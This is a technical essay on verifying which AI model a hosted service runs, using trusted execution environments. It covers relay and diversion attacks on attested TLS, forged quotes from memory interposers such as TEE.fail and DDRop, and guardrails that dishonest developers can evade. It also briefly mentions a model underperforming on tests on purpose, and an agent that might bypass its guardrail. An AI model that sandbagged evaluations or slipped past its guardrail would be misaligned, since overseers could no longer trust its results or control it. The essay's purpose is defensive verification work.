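Suppose the hosting company runs the promised model on server A and the cheaper model on server B. The customer connects to B, which passes the challenge on to A and returns A's quote. The quote has a valid signature, a fresh challenge and the right root hash, so the customer can conclude that A exists but can't tell which server is answering.

Channel binding is meant to prevent this. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) explains that it ensures the party at the other end of a secure connection is the one that went through attestation. In the customer's exchange, hashing the TLS key into the report data provides this binding. B can still forward A's quote, but it can't complete a TLS connection with A's key because it lacks the private half. B would have to steal that private key, whereas it could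 easily relay a quote that contained only a challenge.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined what happens when somebody obtains that key. They studied protocols that deliver the quote during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys. Products differ in what they put in report data to tie the quote to the connection, and the researchers modelled seven options in ProVerif, a tool similar to Tamarin.

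| Value in report data | Known users |
|---|---|
| The random number the client sends in TLS | Meta's AI service, before a change of specification |
| A separate attestation challenge | None listed |
| A value derived from the client's opening message | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| Challenge and opening-message value | None listed |
| Challenge and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated specification |
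| All three | An early IETF draft |

None of the seven stopped a relay. A stolen key would also defeat the customer's own exchange, because it relies on the challenge and the public key, even though it delivers the quote before the handshake instead of during it.

A quote sent with the server's certificate during the handshake can't refer to the final key that encrypts prompts and answers. That key depends on the whole handshake, including a closing message that the server sends after its certificate, and the hardware has to sign the quote before that message exists.

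The researchers want servers to attest after the handshake instead. By then, both ends can derive a number from the connection's final secrets, and the measured program can include it:

report data = H(challenge || public key || session value)

Suppose B has stolen A's TLS key. B's connection to the customer has the session value 41, and its separate connection to A has the value 67. A's program has access only to its own connection, so it puts 67 in the quote. The customer's software rejects the quote because 67 doesn't match 41.

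### How serious the relay flaw is

The flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential virtual machines, is catalogued as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an attacker must first extract the TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a processor flaw. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic later announced a redesign of Cocos AI that reaches what the researchers call level 2, which ties the quote to the handshake's own encryption keys. Sardar and colleagues consider that insufficient because the server hasn't yet authenticated itself at that point and other keys protect the prompts.

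In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that one way of binding a quote to a connection has failed, but that the hardware's signature remains sound. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells an alternative, but the distinction is correct, because a relayed quote still accurately describes A.

Sakurai argues in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that if the quote covers the server's certificate, the private key could leak only through a physical attack. This follows only because Sakurai excludes bugs in the program that holds the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that a program may create a predictable key if its random numbers are poor, which is a reason to doubt that exclusion. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a fault that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

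In the customer's case, the key can leak in a much more ordinary way. Many companies create a TLS key themselves and install it on their servers. A hosting company that does this has a copy of the key and can relay quotes at any time. The customer should therefore check the measured program's source to confirm that the program creates the key inside the TEE and never exports it.

The verifier's code can also be at fault. The advisories that Sardar and colleagues list include one for a version of Cocos AI that could accept AMD evidence with empty report data, and another for Privasys software that accepted quotes not tied to the session. A customer can test for such mistakes by giving the verifier a valid quote from the wrong connection and checking whether the verifier rejects it.

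The IETF's SEAT working group develops standards for attested connections. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. Another draft still attests during the handshake but adds a second attestation afterwards, which may prevent relays. Sardar and colleagues respond that the earlier quote then adds complexity for no benefit. Their document is an individual submission, not the IETF's position, but Privasys has already moved to attestation after the handshake.

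### Diversion to another copy

Diversion, which news coverage has tended to confuse with relays, needs no stolen connection key. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that it works against protocols that send a quote in place of the server's ordinary certificate. One of these, RA-TLS, comes from *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which put the evidence in the certificate to minimise changes to the TLS library. The client learns what software it has reached but not whose server it is, so somebody who controls the network can send the connection to any other machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

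The customer still gets the right model if that machine is sound, because it serves the same weights. But if the machine is compromised, the attacker can send other people's connections to it, so one compromised TEE anywhere endangers every user of the protocol.

The client can reduce this risk by checking an ordinary certificate as well as the quote, provided that both belong to the same endpoint. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which adds such a check to existing software without changing the application or its certificates. But a certificate for the hosting company's web address only shows that the company chose the server. If the company itself has compromised one of its machines, the certificate doesn't protect the customer, who then needs to know which physical machine produced the quote.

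### Signing each answer

Channel binding protects an answer only as far as the end of the connection, which may be a router. The measured program can also sign each answer with a key that it created inside the TEE and that its quote covers, as in the design by Duddu and He. To be useful here, the signature should cover at least:

H(prompt) || H(answer) || weight commitment || challenge

Intermediaries can relay the signed answer but cannot alter it. Including the prompt under the signature prevents the company from attaching the answer to a different question, and including the challenge prevents it from reusing an old answer. The customer's software must reject unsigned answers, or the company could answer every tenth prompt with the cheaper model and omit the signature.

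An unattested server can read each prompt, forward it to the TEE and return the signed answer, so a signature can confirm that the customer got the right model without keeping the prompt private. Channel binding keeps the prompt private but gives an auditor weaker evidence. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so a customer could have invented the transcript, whereas only the TEE should be able to produce the signature. A customer who wants privacy and evidence to show a regulator needs both methods.

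### What can change after the measurement

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, notes that remote attestation lets workload owners verify the *initial* state of their workload.

Suppose a server hashes its weights at 9:05 and answers a customer's challenge at 14:00. The challenge proves the signature is fresh, but not that the weights in GPU memory at 14:00 were the ones hashed at 9:05, or that they were still there at 14:01. If the approved software has a function for changing the model, the weights can change without an attack.

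An adapter is the easiest change to make. Some serving programs, including vLLM, have a setting that lets an operator load one without restarting. A common type adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and B and A share an inner dimension of 16, the adapter has 262,144 numbers for that matrix, about 0.4% of the 67 million in W, so it loads quickly. Servers often keep B and A separate from W, so a new hash of W in GPU memory would still match even though the model now behaves differently. The measured configuration can forbid new adapters, or the measured program can hash each one into a runtime register before using it.

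Weights change far more during training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers while another scores them and adjusts the weights. The first program then loads the new version, perhaps every few minutes. If hashing a model like Kimi K2 took 17 minutes in a single stream, the hashes would fall further behind with each update. Faster hashing could keep up, but nobody has published a weight commitment for a version that is ten minutes old.

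A measured training program could sign a statement linking each version of the weights to the one before, as PAL\*M links a converted model to its source. The customer could then trace the running weights back to a known starting point, but couldn't match them to a published file. An operator who has promised a fixed model doesn't need these statements and should serve the model with software that can't accept updates.

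A memory fault can change a weight without anyone tampering with it. In BF16, the number 0.5 is the bit pattern 0011 1111 0000 0000. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes about 0.504, which nobody is likely to notice. If the second bit flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin the model's answers. Data-centre GPUs have error-correcting memory that repairs most single-bit faults. If a fault goes uncorrected, dm-verity won't detect it, and the quote will look the same.

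Hashing GPU memory periodically or recomputing sampled answers can reveal such a fault. An auditor who finds a single mismatch should ask the operator to reload the weights and repeat the test before suspecting fraud.

### Asking for a second quote

A verifier can reduce the risk of outdated evidence by asking for quotes more often. Sardar and colleagues write that continuous attestation is generally required, and one advisory they list concerns a state that could change between the check and its use. But even with a quote every ten minutes, an operator could switch models and switch back between quotes.

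A runtime register helps here because it keeps its old entries. Suppose the customer obtains a quote at 14:00 and another at 15:00. If the operator loads an adapter at 14:20 and removes it at 14:40, the adapter will still be in the second quote's log, as long as the measured program recorded it. If both quotes also contain the same public key, which the program creates at each start and never stores, the customer knows the machine didn't restart and clear its registers in between.

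It is therefore worth requesting a quote after the last answer as well as before the first, because the later quote can reveal a bad answer, though only after the fact.

Signed answers leave a smaller gap if each signature covers the hash of the weights and any adapter in use at the time. In both cases, the customer trusts the measured program to detect and record every change, although it can record an adapter it loads itself but not a flipped bit.

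### Forged quotes

A forged quote has a valid signature on a false statement, so the customer can't conclude anything from its measurements. Several published attacks forge quotes or come close, and most use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

The equipment for such attacks used to look expensive. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites an earlier estimate of about 170,000 dollars. In autumn 2025, two teams published attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Their interposers cost between 50 and 1,000 dollars, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Intel acknowledged that both attacks could be used against assets protected by its SGX enclaves, including attestation keys.

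| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Effect on attestation | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX quotes | None |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX quotes | None |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Forged AMD reports | Firmware update |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access and control of the host | $159 in parts | False launch measurement in a TDX quote | None |

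TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a quote containing any measurements they choose, for software running on a computer with no TEE. Duddu and He's design trusts any attestation signed with the manufacturer's key, and most verifiers make a similar assumption.

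The attacker needs physical access to only one genuine machine, and it doesn't have to be the one that serves the customer. A hosting company could buy a single Intel server, extract its key and use it to forge quotes for an entire data centre without physically tampering with any machine there.

The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a chat program for language models that passed NVIDIA's check without any TEE protection. NVIDIA's signature was genuine, but the software in the confidential virtual machine connects a GPU report to a particular server, and an attacker who forges the CPU quote doesn't need to run that software. Adding a GPU report to a CPU quote therefore gives the customer less independent confirmation than signatures from two manufacturers might suggest.

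On AMD hardware, the team recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest protection switched on. That key doesn't sign AMD's reports, but the attack could still be serious for the customer, because the company could use a stolen TLS or answer-signing key to impersonate an honest server. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

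The Fabricked attack needs no equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a team at ETH Zurich showed in April 2026 that a malicious host could read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The host could also switch on debug mode after the virtual machine had passed attestation. AMD treated this as a flaw in its product and issued firmware updates, because SEV-SNP is supposed to resist software attacks by the host.

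The DDRop attack followed in September 2026 and doesn't require a stolen key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 worth of parts and reports that someone can install the board in minutes, after which the attack runs entirely in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers changed the stored launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, and Intel's module then signed the false value. Runtime registers wouldn't have exposed the change, because the software inside such a machine can fill them with the approved digests.

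TDX has a default mode of memory protection and an optional, stronger one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read another customer's memory and switched on debug mode in that customer's virtual machine, but demonstrated both only in the default mode. Forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine works in both modes, and this is the result that matters to a customer who suspects the operator. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited.

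### When the owner is the party being checked

Intel and AMD don't regard these physical attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) says the attack doesn't change its earlier statement to the same effect. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

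This position is reasonable for a laboratory that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about hackers or a dishonest administrator, because the provider's guards and locked doors protect the laboratory too. It is much less reasonable for a customer checking a hosting company that owns its machines, or a regulator checking a developer with its own data centre, because the party being checked employs the guards and the technicians who open the servers.

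At these prices, the equipment is no deterrent. If an eight-GPU server earns 20 dollars an hour, DDRop's parts cost as much as the server earns in eight hours. The risk of being caught is a stronger deterrent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, calls an interposer attack "loud" because several people in a large data centre would have to know about it. This argument is reasonable for DDRop, which an operator would have to install in each server that reports a false measurement of itself. It is less reassuring for TEE.fail, where a couple of people with one server might be enough.

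ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises users who face this kind of adversary to avoid shared infrastructure from providers they can't trust, and to use confidential computing as extra protection on dedicated hardware. This advice suits a laboratory that can buy its own servers, but a regulator can't follow it because the servers it needs to check belong to someone else.

Published severity scores are a poor guide to this risk. Sardar and colleagues compare their relay flaw's score of 7.5 with lower scores for other attacks, and conclude that attested TLS is currently one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But TEE.fail has no score because the manufacturers consider it out of scope, even though it lets an attacker forge quotes, which mislead the customer more completely than relayed ones.

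### Putting the machine in someone else's hands

The best available remedy is to keep the company being checked away from the hardware. A hosting company that rents confidential servers from a large cloud provider controls the software but can't open the machines. The customer then has to trust the cloud provider not to help the company cheat, which is easier to accept than trusting the company to check itself.

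If a developer owns its data centre, an auditor would need an independent custodian, or seals and cameras that the developer can't defeat. A single inspection isn't enough, because installing DDRop takes one short visit and an interposer could arrive inside a new server.

The customer also needs evidence of who holds the machine, which an ordinary quote doesn't provide. Every major CPU with a TEE has a unique identifier that appears in its quote or in the manufacturer's certificates. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each machine it guards. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then confirms that the identifier matches one of those certificates. In tests on Intel hardware, this added about 5 milliseconds.

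Checking a quote's chip identifier against the custodian's list detects quotes forged with a key stolen from an unlisted chip. Intel's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so the forged quote still carries that chip's identifier. Several schemes rely on the same idea.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD only; apparently not open to other organisations |
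| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype; tested on Arm only in emulation |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a TPM | Slower, and adds the TPM's own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud | Witnesses from several organisations | Costly to register each machine |

The second row gives the customer little assurance if the owner is the hosting company, because the company would be vouching for its own good behaviour. Sakurai's threat model likewise assumes that nobody can physically attack the machines the organisation manages. Proof of Cloud suits a distrustful customer better because outsiders have to verify where the machine is, but so far it relies on people visiting individual servers.

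According to the Ritual developer's essay, Microsoft's attestation includes a certificate chain that identifies a machine as part of Azure, while Google signed no such statement for TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines. Someone could therefore run the same Google firmware on a machine in their basement and produce a quote that looks identical. The essay says Google was working to close this gap, and a customer should ask whether that work has finished.

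Location evidence can also go out of date, so a custodian has to revoke a server's certificate when it sells or retires the server. It should also factory-reset a second-hand Intel machine before vouching for it, in case somebody extracted the key earlier. Under Intel's endorsement scheme, the reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates its old endorsements.

Sakurai argues that the same certificates also counter relays and diversion, since a connection can only reach a guarded machine. They do limit these attacks, but a guarded machine can still leak its TLS key through a software bug, so custody evidence should supplement a session value in report data, not replace it.

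### Revoking keys and requiring patches

Revocation depends on somebody knowing that a key has leaked. The verifier checks a list of withdrawn certificates and rejects quotes that depend on one. But extracting a key with TEE.fail doesn't change the machine's status, so Intel and the customer may never find out. A verification service might become suspicious if one chip's identifier appeared in quotes from a hundred servers, so services have good reason to share the identifiers they see. A custodian can withdraw its own certificate at once, while reporting a compromised machine to the manufacturer may take longer.

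There is less to revoke after a DDRop attack, because no key has leaked and the genuine processor signs the false measurement. Only removing the attacked machine from the approved list would help.

Patching the firmware is the right answer to Fabricked. AMD derives the key that signs attestation reports from the chip's secret and firmware version, so updating the firmware changes the key. A verifier can set a minimum version and reject signatures from older ones. The operator has to restart the server to install the update.

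No such update is coming for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor) can't change the memory encryption in existing chips. They expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Memory that detects stale data

A lasting fix would have to change how processors protect memory. Current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. TEE.fail depends on this repetition, which lets an observer compare ciphertexts. The chips can also verify that data was encrypted with the right key but not that it is the latest version, and DDRop depends on this lack of freshness.

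Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had better protection, but for at most 512 megabytes of memory. Server chips dropped it to support as much as a terabyte. The usual way to guarantee freshness is a hash tree or something similar over all of memory, which the processor must update on every write. If each node has eight branches and each block is 64 bytes, a tree over 512 megabytes has eight levels and a tree over a terabyte has twelve. The extra levels are manageable, but the additional memory traffic slows down every program.

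Tamper-detecting chips are another possibility. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a family of AMD processors with a layer of sensors that stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with it. These aren't server CPUs, and AMD doesn't expect samples until the second half of 2027. The sensors guard the back of the chip, not the memory modules beside it, so it isn't clear that the same design in a server would stop an interposer.

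### Comparing different hardware

Relying on more than one manufacturer helps only if their evidence is independent. TEE.fail shows that an Intel quote and an NVIDIA report supposedly from the same server are not independent.

A better check is for the customer to send the same prompts to two complete systems, such as an Intel-based server from one operator and an AMD-based server from another, with the same GPUs and settings, and compare the answers. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to corrupt both systems in the same way. But a company that owns both servers can tamper with both, so having different owners matters more than having different brands of chip.

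A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which operator is dishonest. To settle it, the customer needs a third system or an auditor who has the weights and can recompute the answer. That is straightforward for an open model, which anyone can host. For a secret model, the comparison means giving the weights to another operator, and each additional operator gives thieves another place to steal them from.

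## What a hash says about weights the verifier cannot inspect

A laboratory that keeps its weights secret can still publish their hash, and its servers can produce quotes that contain it. The verifier can check those quotes but cannot find out what data the hash was computed from.

With an open model such as Kimi K2, anyone can download the files, repeat the packaging and arrive at the same root hash. A matching attestation quote then identifies a file that many people have used and tested. With secret weights, the developer supplies the reference value and nobody outside can recompute it. The verifier learns only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", and can't tell whether it is the model described in the developer's safety report or one that nobody has tested.

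Imamura traces the problem to *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), in which Sadeghi and Stüble argued that a verifier usually cares about a machine's properties rather than its exact configuration. For example, it may want to know whether the machine keeps programs separate or complies with privacy law. Their worry was partly commercial. No verifier could assess every operating system at every patch level, so verifiers would accept only a few mainstream ones, and Linux users might be shut out.

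The problem is harder for weights than for software, because people can read software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", and that a measurement identifies trustworthy code only if it can be traced to source that somebody has audited and can rebuild. Xie, Wu and colleagues kept the trusted part of their own program, a relay for AI requests, to 851 lines. When they planted ten faults in it, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Nobody can review a model's weights this way, and even a verifier who has all the weights must run the model to learn much about what it does.

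Making the serving software open source doesn't let a customer inspect the weights. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* page describes a hosted service whose software is open source and reproducibly built, with signed policies that list the expected measurements. The measured items include the firmware, kernel, container policy and "inference workload", but the page doesn't mention weights, so a customer would need to ask whether any of the measurements covers them. If one does, the customer can confirm that the weights haven't changed, but still has to trust Cohere about what they are.

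### What a bare hash is good for

A verifier can compare weight hashes even without a description of the weights. If a server's quotes from Monday and Tuesday contain the same weight hash, the server loaded the same weights on both days. If servers in Dublin and Singapore report the same hash, they loaded the same model. If an auditor tested weights in March, a June quote with the same hash can show that the public is getting the model the auditor tested.

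That last comparison works only if the auditor knows the hash of the model it tested. If the auditor sends questions over the internet and the developer emails a hash afterwards, the auditor has only the developer's word that the hash belongs to the model that answered. The program that runs the test has to compute the hash itself, and the auditor needs a quote for that program.

A published hash also ties the developer's hands in a later dispute. If a model causes harm, investigators can demand the file that matches the hash in the quotes from that day, and the developer can't give them a better-behaved substitute. *Attestable Audits* gives a related example, in which the operator of a self-driving car has to show a court after an accident that the model driving at the time was one that had undergone a proper audit. (The developer could delete the file, but a regulator can make it an offence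 to do so.)

A new hash can't show whether the developer made a small safety fix or replaced the model entirely. Developers update their models often, so an auditor who can only compare hashes has to start again with each release.

### Attaching a property to a hash

To learn something about secret weights, the verifier needs a second signed statement. Let h be the weight hash and P a property:

1. A certificate states that the weights with hash h have property P.
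2. A quote shows that a server loaded the weights with hash h.
3. The server therefore loaded weights that have property P.

In the original scheme of Sadeghi and Stüble, a trusted third party examines a configuration and signs the certificate. The verifier can then ask for P instead of h and accept any updated version that has a certificate for P. They also proposed ways to prove that a valid certificate exists without showing the verifier the configuration. But the third party still has to examine the system, and everyone has to trust that party, which also needs a way to withdraw a certificate that turns out to be wrong.

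A TEE can do part of the third party's job when P is the result of a computation, such as "this model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of these prompts", rather than a broader claim such as "this model is safe". PAL\*M can sign computed results from evaluations as well as conversions.

*Attestable Audits* describes a full procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
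2. An approved program starts in a TEE and obtains a quote, which the developer and the auditor each check.
3. The developer sends the program the weights and the auditor sends it the test, both encrypted so that only that program can read them, as in key release.
4. The program decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the record.
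5. The hardware signs the hashes of the model, test code and questions together with one overall result, which goes into a public log.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounded to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: exam questions, summaries and potentially toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary servers and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

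| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary, 4 cores | Ordinary, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Exam accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The researchers report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by the paper's prices that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core server, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. Neither figure shows what an audit would cost today. The researchers expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary one, but well-tuned confidential GPUs now lose only a few percent of their throughput.

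The spread of scores is a more lasting problem. The same 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the exam questions in three runs, which the researchers attributed to random sampling. If a regulator allowed at most 2% toxic answers, this model would fail in the enclave and pass on the eight-core server. A certificate should therefore specify the random seed or state a margin of error.

The procedure also lets a developer audit a quantised model and then serve the full one, with a signed record that the quantised model was made from the full one. That record does not show that the two behave alike. In the researchers' test, exam accuracy differed by 7.5 points between the 4-bit model in the enclave and the 16-bit model on the GPU, although they attribute part of the gap to a different context size. A cautious regulator would want a score for the version that the public uses.

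Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would let each reader of the result choose which manufacturer to trust. But it would also put the weights and the secret questions in more TEEs, and a break in any one of those could expose them.

### From the certificate to the running server

Imamura's architecture, confusingly also called attestable audit, starts from the assumption that the developer may be dishonest. It was designed mainly for secret software, where an attestable build links the source code to the running program. Weights need no build step, so two pieces of evidence are enough:

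audit certificate: (h, test configuration, verdict)

server's evidence: (server measurement, h)

The test program and the serving program must both be open to inspection, so the verifier can work out their expected measurements. The verifier checks the signature and measurement on each piece of evidence, then checks that h is the same in both. If the developer presents a valid certificate for a different model, the last check fails.

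The certificate doesn't need a fresh challenge because it describes a finished computation, and one certificate can cover any number of servers. But if the manufacturer revokes the firmware version that was running during the audit, certificates signed under that version stop being valid and someone has to run the test again.

Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the audit, because a developer that tests its own model on its own server could forge the certificate with an extracted key. The prototype only checks a Python script for syntax errors and runs a security scanner on it, so nobody has yet used it to certify a property of model weights.

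A developer can also mislead people with genuine certificates, by running many audits and publishing only the favourable ones. Imamura warns that a verdict doesn't mean "no audit ever failed". Random variation makes this easy to exploit. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, about what the three exam scores above suggest, and the pass mark is three points above the model's average. A single run then passes about 7% of the time. If the developer runs the audit 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is

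1 − 0.933²⁰ ≈ 75%

Imamura proposes that the verifier specify in advance which audit configurations it requires. This stops a developer from picking a favorable test, but not from repeating the required one. To stop that too, the test program could record each audit in a public log before the audit starts and run only with a receipt, so that abandoned runs would be visible.

### Looking inside the model

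Auditors learn little about a model from a benchmark score, and a model may deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Auditors who can study the model's internal calculations are more likely to notice this, but laboratories are reluctant to allow it because the weights might leak.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a "clean room" meant to solve this problem. Their company, Tinfoil, built it with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The laboratory supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the tests, as in an attestable audit, but the auditor can also record activations (the intermediate values inside the network), alter them, and trace which experts in a mixture-of-experts model handle each token. Its controls on outgoing data are essential, because an auditor who could export data without limit might learn a great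 deal about the weights.

Pour Demain tested the arrangement with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs, using vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, for the analysis. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode slowed the work by 33 to 38%, and they trace most of the slowdown to how vllm-lens works. Serving programs normally record the sequence of GPU instructions needed for one token and replay it with a single command. Because vllm-lens has to run its own code between layers, it turns this recording off, and the CPU then sends hundreds of separate commands for each token over the encrypted connection.

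| Set-up | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM, recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

These times appear to come from a different model. Confidential mode added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's run time with recording on and 33.4% with vllm-lens. Switching off the recording makes the model more than three times slower even on an ordinary server, so most of the slowdown from inspecting the model's internals does not come from confidentiality. Either slowdown should be acceptable for an audit, which needs far fewer tokens than a public service.

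The partners have shown that the tools run on a very large model, but not that a laboratory will let outsiders use them on secret weights. The claim that auditors know they're testing the correct weights also needs qualifying. Auditors know the hash of the weights in the clean room, but to find out whether the public is using the same weights, they need a quote from the public service with the same hash.

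### When the attested program is the wrong protection

Some developers will want to prove that a safety measure is in place without proving anything about the model. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for this, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's answers or actions and blocks those that break a rule. Theirs is open source and runs in a TEE. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and every answer passes through the guardrail before the hardware signs it.

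The researchers simulated attacks by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed statement or the answer itself, and verification of the proof failed every time, as intended. Running in the TEE made responses 25 to 38% slower, and the signature added about a tenth of a second.

The guardrails themselves performed much less well. One, which used Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe content, caught only 54% of it, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. A user could therefore receive a harmful answer with valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Jin and colleagues add that a dishonest developer can study the open-source guardrail and find wording that it fails to catch. They give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way while presenting valid proofs. The private agent, which nothing measures, may also be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands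 inside the TEE.

The prototype ran Llama Guard on an outside service, not in the TEE. The signed statement therefore shows that the program called that service for a judgement, but not which weights produced the judgement.

The same limit applies when a public body uses a model to make decisions. The proposal in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* would show applicants that the approved model scored their applications using the approved rubric. If the rubric favours applicants from famous universities, attestation proves only that the agency applied that bias consistently. The paper notes a conflict of interest when the agency that runs the model also keeps the list of approved hashes, and suggests that an independent body keep the list instead.

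### Claims about other machines and other copies

Regulators often want assurances that cover more than one server, such as that a dangerous model isn't running anywhere, or that a laboratory's own staff use the same model that the auditor tested. A quote describes the virtual machine that produced it, so it can't support claims about machines that produced no quote.

| Claim | Why a quote can't support it | What would help |
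|---|---|---|
| No other model runs here | The host can run other machines beside the attested one | A hardware inventory, records of all work, power readings, inspections |
| No other copy exists | Copying a file doesn't change it or its hash | Keys that only approved TEEs have ever held, whistleblowers |
| Every request went to this model | The operator can send some requests elsewhere | An attested router, signed answers, a complete log of network traffic |
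| The laboratory uses this model internally | The quote may come from the public service alone | Records from internal clusters, network limits, staff interviews |

Measured software can narrow the first claim a little by refusing to load a second model in its own virtual machine, but it cannot control what runs in other virtual machines or other buildings.

For the second claim, a key broker's log can list every machine that received the decryption key. But if the laboratory trained the model on ordinary servers, the weights existed unencrypted before the log began, and any administrator could have copied them. Even if the weights had never left a TEE, the verifier would still have to trust every program that ever held the key.

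Customers can check the third claim for their own requests by verifying the connection or the signature on each answer. A provider's attestation may not go that far by default. Prem, a company that sells confidential AI services, tells customers that its attestation doesn't prove every detail of scheduling, load balancing or billing. A regulator who wants to check everybody's requests has a harder task. The measured program could number its answers, so that a missing number would reveal a deleted record. But a request that the operator sent to a different server would never get a number, so it would leave no gap.

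The fourth claim is the hardest to check from outside, because a laboratory's own researchers have no particular reason to ask for quotes.

### Making the records add up

To prove that a data centre did not carry out a forbidden training run, a verifier needs a complete record of what the data centre computed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one approach, compute accounting. Each job leaves a signed receipt, and the receipts together must account for the data centre's whole capacity. If they do, and none of them describes a forbidden run, the verifier can conclude that none took place there.

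Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPUs. In a 30-day month they can supply 7.2 million GPU-hours, and the laboratory produces receipts for 6.9 million. The other 300,000 might be idle time, repairs or an undeclared project. If the verifier can use power readings to estimate the total work done to within 5%, the estimate could be off by 360,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run 500 GPUs in secret all month. Whether that matters depends on what 500 GPUs can do. In a data centre ten times the size, the same 5% would be 5,000 GPUs.

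Ordinary attestation doesn't produce a complete set of receipts, because using a TEE is optional and an operator who wants to hide a job can run it without one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, suggests chips whose secure boot nobody can disable without being detected. Every chip would then have to run system software that records its work, and the owner couldn't discard the records.

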